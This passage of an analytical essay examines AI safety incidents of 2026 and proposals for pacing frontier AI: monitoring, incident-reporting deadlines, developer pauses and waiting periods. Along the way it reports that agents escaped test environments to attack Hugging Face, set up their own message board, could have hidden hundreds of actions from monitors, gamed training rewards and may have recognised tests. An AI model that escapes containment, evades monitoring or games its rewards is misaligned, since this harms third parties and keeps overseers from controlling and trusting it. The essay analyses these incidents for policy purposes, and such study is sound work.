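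Both findings are reasons to give less weight to a clean test result, including GPT-6 Astra's in OpenAI's test of whether models stay within their permitted targets. Astra may be better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol, or it may have been better at recognising the test. Neither finding shows that any current model has a hidden long-term aim.

### Did the warnings of 2026 come in time?

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It announced stricter alignment requirements, better isolated test environments and more computing power for monitoring its models' reasoning. Nvidia responded by launching an alliance of more than 40 companies and other groups to share open security tools, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. People who favour iterative deployment can reasonably say that this is how it should work, because the attack revealed a danger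 while the damage was still limited, and OpenAI changed its methods before releasing its next major model.

However, the warning was nearly missed. Linch argues in *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace* that it was lucky anyone discovered the attack, and that OpenAI probably felt forced to disclose it partly because Hugging Face had already gone public. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that critics asked why OpenAI had not stopped its tests when it found that the agents had built their own message board. OpenAI also gave the outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, only six days in its offices and did not let them examine the agents' earlier escapes.

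By the three requirements, the sign came early enough, in May, but OpenAI did not recognise how serious it was or respond adequately until after the attack in July. The warning came too late to protect Hugging Face, though it may have come in time to prevent something worse.

People also disagree about what the attack was a warning of. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, sees it as a problem with computer systems more than with alignment. If he is right, better isolation could prevent most similar attacks, and the incident is little evidence of what more capable models would try to do. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* points out that little about the attack was new, and asks why it got people's attention when earlier signs had not.

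*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, which supports MIRI's call for a halt to more capable AI, suggests that many people are waiting for more evidence partly because the harm AI does now is so much smaller than the harm it might do later. The 2026 incidents are good evidence that capable agents will break through security barriers to complete a task, and that developers can miss this for weeks. But these agents left records that investigators could read afterwards, so the incidents are much weaker evidence about whether people would get any warning from a system that was trying to hide.

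## How can warning come sooner, or the next step later?

When people discover harm too slowly for it to guide the next step, they can try to get warning sooner or take the next step later. Getting warning sooner is usually less burdensome than waiting. Better monitoring could have exposed some of the break-ins of 2026 within hours, because the agents left records. For a harm that takes years to appear, people need a test that predicts it or a limit on how many people are exposed in the meantime.

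AI developers also paused some of their work several times in 2026, for 11 days to six weeks or more. These pauses were too short for slow harm to appear. They were useful mainly because developers spent them looking for faults.

### Tests that predict slow harm

In the earlier example of a step whose harm takes 20 years on average to appear, the best plan was to wait 32 years, which was worth only 0.8. Suppose a test could immediately detect 80 per cent of harmful steps and never rejected a safe one. It would provide as much evidence as the 32-year wait, and the plan would be worth 8 − 20 × 0.2 = 4. But if the test detected only half of harmful steps, relying on it would be worth −2, which is worse than giving up the step. The test must detect at least 60 per cent of harmful steps to break even.

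In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out a strict condition for using a stand-in measure in drug trials. The measure must predict the outcome that matters, and the treatment must affect that outcome only through the measure. If the treatment also affects the outcome in some other way, the measure can improve while patients get worse.

This happened with two heart drugs, encainide and flecainide. People who have many extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested the two drugs in patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients taking the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo. The drugs suppressed the extra beats but apparently also triggered fatal heart rhythms.

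Training can also teach an AI model to pass a test without making it safer. Anthropic therefore tries not to reward or penalise a model for its written reasoning, because doing so might teach it to hide what it is doing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company accidentally rewarded or penalised written reasoning in a fraction of its training runs.

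Anthropic also acknowledges that its audits before release did not reveal faults as severe as those behind its models' break-ins. It has since added a hacking exercise that the model cannot solve using only the permitted targets, to see whether the model goes beyond them. This should help detect the same fault in later models, but it could still miss a different one.

Cheating during training may be a better early indicator. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks in simulated environments and receives rewards for good results. Sometimes the model gets the reward without doing the task. In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs of this in Claude Mythos Preview, which had begun writing notes to an imaginary reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training.

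To find out what such cheating leads to, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that allowed it. In later simulations, the model broke out of its restricted environment and attacked other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several public models misbehaved as much. This is good evidence that cheating in training can cause more dangerous behaviour later, so developers should watch for such cheating. It doesn't show how much cheating is safe, because this model received far more encouragement to cheat than an ordinary one.

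### Noticing harm sooner

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI extended automatic monitoring to all reinforcement learning and all tests in which its most capable models use tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under a rule like this, OpenAI might have stopped its tests on 27 June, when staff investigated an alert and let the tests continue.

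The monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. That is a lot, but unlike a pause, monitoring lets a company keep using its models.

Monitoring still depends on how people respond to alerts. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false alarms, so models kept training in flawed environments for longer than they should have. Monitors can also have gaps. METR and Redwood Research found a weakness at OpenAI that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

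Outsiders could check such claims if they worked inside the company permanently. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September that every leading developer give independent evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. The evaluators would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products, and report incidents, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had only six days in OpenAI's offices.

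Lawmakers have set deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report them "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to comply with the Act, sets deadlines in days. Two US state laws also set deadlines: California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

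| Rules | Incident | Deadline for first report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU code of practice | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
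| California | The same, with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

These deadlines begin only when the developer knows of the incident or has reason to suspect it. They can shorten the time between a company discovering an incident and others learning of it, but they don't make the company look for incidents. OpenAI has now told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which it found by searching its records after the Hugging Face attack.

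The definitions also leave gaps. In California, a developer's loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Apparently nobody was hurt in the break-ins of 2026, so a developer could argue that it had no duty to report most of them under California's rules. The EU code's category of cybersecurity breaches fits the break-ins better. A near miss, such as the alert on 27 June, would have been the most useful warning, but it might not qualify under either set of rules.

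### Keeping the ability to withdraw

Recognizing harm quickly helps only if someone can then stop the exposure. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o within about a day, but a developer that has published a model's weights cannot withdraw the model, because anyone with a copy can keep running it and remove its safeguards.

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, and OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 was an early attempt to do it in stages. The company feared that people would use the model to produce misleading text in bulk. It published a version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights) in February, larger versions in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

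During those nine months OpenAI looked for misuse and worked with outside researchers. A Cornell survey found that people rated text from the full model only slightly more credible than text from the previous version, at 6.91 out of 10 compared with 6.72. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But two Brown University graduates had already published their own copy of the full model in August, so OpenAI could no longer have kept that capability from the public.

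Developers who want to publish a model's weights can first offer the model as a service they control. The break-ins of 2026 took up to 22 weeks to become public, so six months of controlled use would give harms of that kind time to emerge while the developer could still withdraw the model. The wait would also delay the benefits for researchers and small companies that need their own copies, and a rival might publish a similar model first.

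### An interval, a gate or a cap

If warning cannot come soon enough, there are three ways to delay or limit the next step. A fixed interval makes everyone wait for a set time. A gate stays closed until someone produces specified evidence, however long that takes. A cap lets people continue but limits the scale of what they do until the results are in. Sentinel dosing in drug trials combines all three, since one person takes the drug first and the others wait for a set period and a satisfactory result.

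| Latency | Most suitable rule | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known and fairly short | Fixed interval | The next step may be larger |
| Unknown | Gate opened by evidence | The evidence may be misleading |
| Very long | Cap on exposure or scale | Some people go without the benefits |

The main proposal for a fixed interval comes from Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. He wants the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop the next one, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. The purpose is to keep AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can follow. But the wait would also leave time for harm to appear. With exponential latency, the share that would show is:

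| Wait | Mean latency 12 weeks | Mean latency 2 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | 15% | 2% |
| 60 days | 51% | 8% |
| 90 days | 66% | 12% |

Ninety days would therefore be a reasonable interval for harms like the break-ins, but not for a loss of skill that takes years. These figures also apply only if people use the model during the wait. If it goes unused, only tests can reveal problems. Anthropic's rule allows safety and security work with the new model in those two weeks, which gives its staff some chance to notice faults.

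Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. His interval would probably provide much less time. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep working with the previous AI system, which is only slightly worse. The figures depend on an uncertain forecast of how AI will speed up research, but the reason for the small effect is convincing.

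During even a short delay, people could die whom AI would have saved. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 21 million people would die during a delay of 126 days. Suppose, generously, that superintelligence would have prevented all of those deaths. Counting only people alive now, the delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the risk of human extinction by more than about a quarter of a percentage point. If nobody learned anything during the delay and the risk stayed the same, no lives saved would offset those deaths.

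People also object that progress continues during a pause and then arrives all at once. A developer that releases models half as often but improves them just as quickly takes steps twice as large. At the recent rate of 0.4 points a week on Epoch's index, extending the interval from 7 to 14 weeks would raise the average step from about 3 points to almost 6. The harm from each step would then be harder to predict from the step before it. A pause avoids this only if it slows the work that makes models more capable, or if a cap limits the size of the next step.

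A gate is better when nobody knows the latency, because nobody can say how long to wait. The evidence required to pass it should be something other than time passing without visible harm. For example, developers might have to find the cause of an earlier failure and show that the repair survives determined attempts to defeat it. A gate is also the only one of the three rules that could help with a model that hides its aims, provided researchers develop a test that can detect them. But a developer with a commercial reason to proceed may accept weak evidence, so someone else should decide whether it is good enough.

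When harm takes decades to appear, capping the number of users may be the only practical choice. Suppose a product has a million users, use doubles every year, and it injures one user in a thousand after ten years. Without a cap, about a billion people will have used it by the time the first injuries appear, and about a million of them will be injured. If use is capped at the first million people, about a thousand people will be injured. Those kept from using the product lose any benefit it would have brought them, so the cap should rise as evidence of safety accumulates.

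Limiting the number of users works for harms that grow with use, such as emotional dependence. It does little about harms that a single copy of a model could cause, which require a cap on capability. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something like this on the same day as Amodei's second essay. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that they want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and to prove their safeguards before crossing each one. This would require a reliable measure of intelligence beyond the human level, which nobody has.

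### The pauses of 2026

Most of the pauses in the table ended when the developer decided its safeguards were good enough, so they were closer to gates than to fixed intervals.

| Pause | Trigger | Length | What stopped | Condition for restarting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, April | Faulty training environments appeared faster than staff could check them | About a month | Changes to training environments | Each repaired environment passes a new review |
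| OpenAI, summer | Hugging Face attack | 2 weeks | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Better isolation and monitoring |
| OpenAI, largest run | The same attack, and Astra's hacking ability | Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | New safety and security requirements in place |
| Anthropic, August | Its models' break-ins | Several weeks for training | Outside hacking tests, internal ones briefly, and riskier training environments | New monitoring, and stricter practices for outside testers |
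| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet | 11 days | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Repairs after attempts to break out |
| Anthropic, November | No incident | At least 6 weeks | Initial training of its next model | Satisfactory security and alignment |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused its largest run until new requirements were in place. This temporarily capped scale, but OpenAI kept using smaller runs to study how the models behaved and to test its safeguards. When the largest run restarted, some small experimental runs stayed on hold.

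Anthropic also restarted in stages. By the end of August it had resumed its hacking tests and most of its training, but it kept some of the riskier environments closed until staff could review them by hand or the company could improve its monitoring.

During several of these pauses, developers learned something they probably would not have learned by carrying on. During the April freeze, Anthropic found problems in more than a tenth of its training environments. In September, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted systems, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's conclusion that it found no easy route that agents could use without its monitors detecting it. Both developers were looking for faults, and a longer pause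 without that work might have revealed nothing.

The September pause also shows that the gate in August opened too early or tested for the wrong things. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, and 23 days later a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. But OpenAI stopped that incident much sooner than the escapes that began in May, so its monitoring had probably improved.

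Tests before release also led OpenAI to hold models back. In August, early results suggested that GPT-6 Astra might be able to break into well-protected systems by itself, so OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened and tested the safeguards. The company later scrapped the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that model had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits in internal tests.

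Anthropic's latest pause is the only one in the table that did not follow a known failure. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continue and will make up for part of the delay. Amodei says the pause will last beyond January if the company has not made enough progress on security.

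Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check any of this. Outsiders never saw the original date for the training run and won't see the new one, and Anthropic alone decides when its work is good enough. But the article accepts that a delay probably happened, because the company had already reported one in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. Embedded evaluators could settle these doubts if they were free to publish what they found.

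### Pausing together

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in which they argued that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. The signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to The AI Daily Brief. They asked governments to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but did not call for an immediate slowdown.

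By September Amodei wanted to go further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Besides embedded evaluators, he proposed that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that those countries' governments seek an agreement with China. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

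Competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking the law. Nine days after the essay appeared, the Associated Press reported an antitrust lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI of coordinating a slowdown at the expense of paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The lawsuit does not prove there was an agreement, but the risk of being sued could discourage companies from making the promises that would let each of them wait. Amodei had acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

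He now wants Congress to require risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators and the 60-to-90-day interval, and to grant broader powers to slow development. A law would bind even companies that don't want to pause, and companies would not need to trust one another's promises. By early December, eleven weeks after his first essay, Congress had not passed such a law. The only joint commitment was the voluntary accord that several companies had signed at the White House.

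David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to keep out small ones. Big developers can easily afford audits, he argues, but the many businesses that build small, specialised models can't. Congress could meet much of this objection by applying the rules only to the most capable models. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* already defines pacing to cover only AI above a specified level of capability. This limit would exempt smaller models that people can download and alter, some of which may also be dangerous.

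An American law would not slow Chinese developers. Amodei rejects a complete halt partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He also thinks developers can make it safe with somewhat more time. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) replies that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

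The two men disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to control superintelligence. If it takes one or two years, the United States might be able to use its lead to wait. If it takes ten, no pause by one country can be long enough, and a pause that ends before the problem is solved mostly postpones the danger. An agreement with China would also need a way for each side to check that the other was complying, one of the tools the July letter asked governments to develop.
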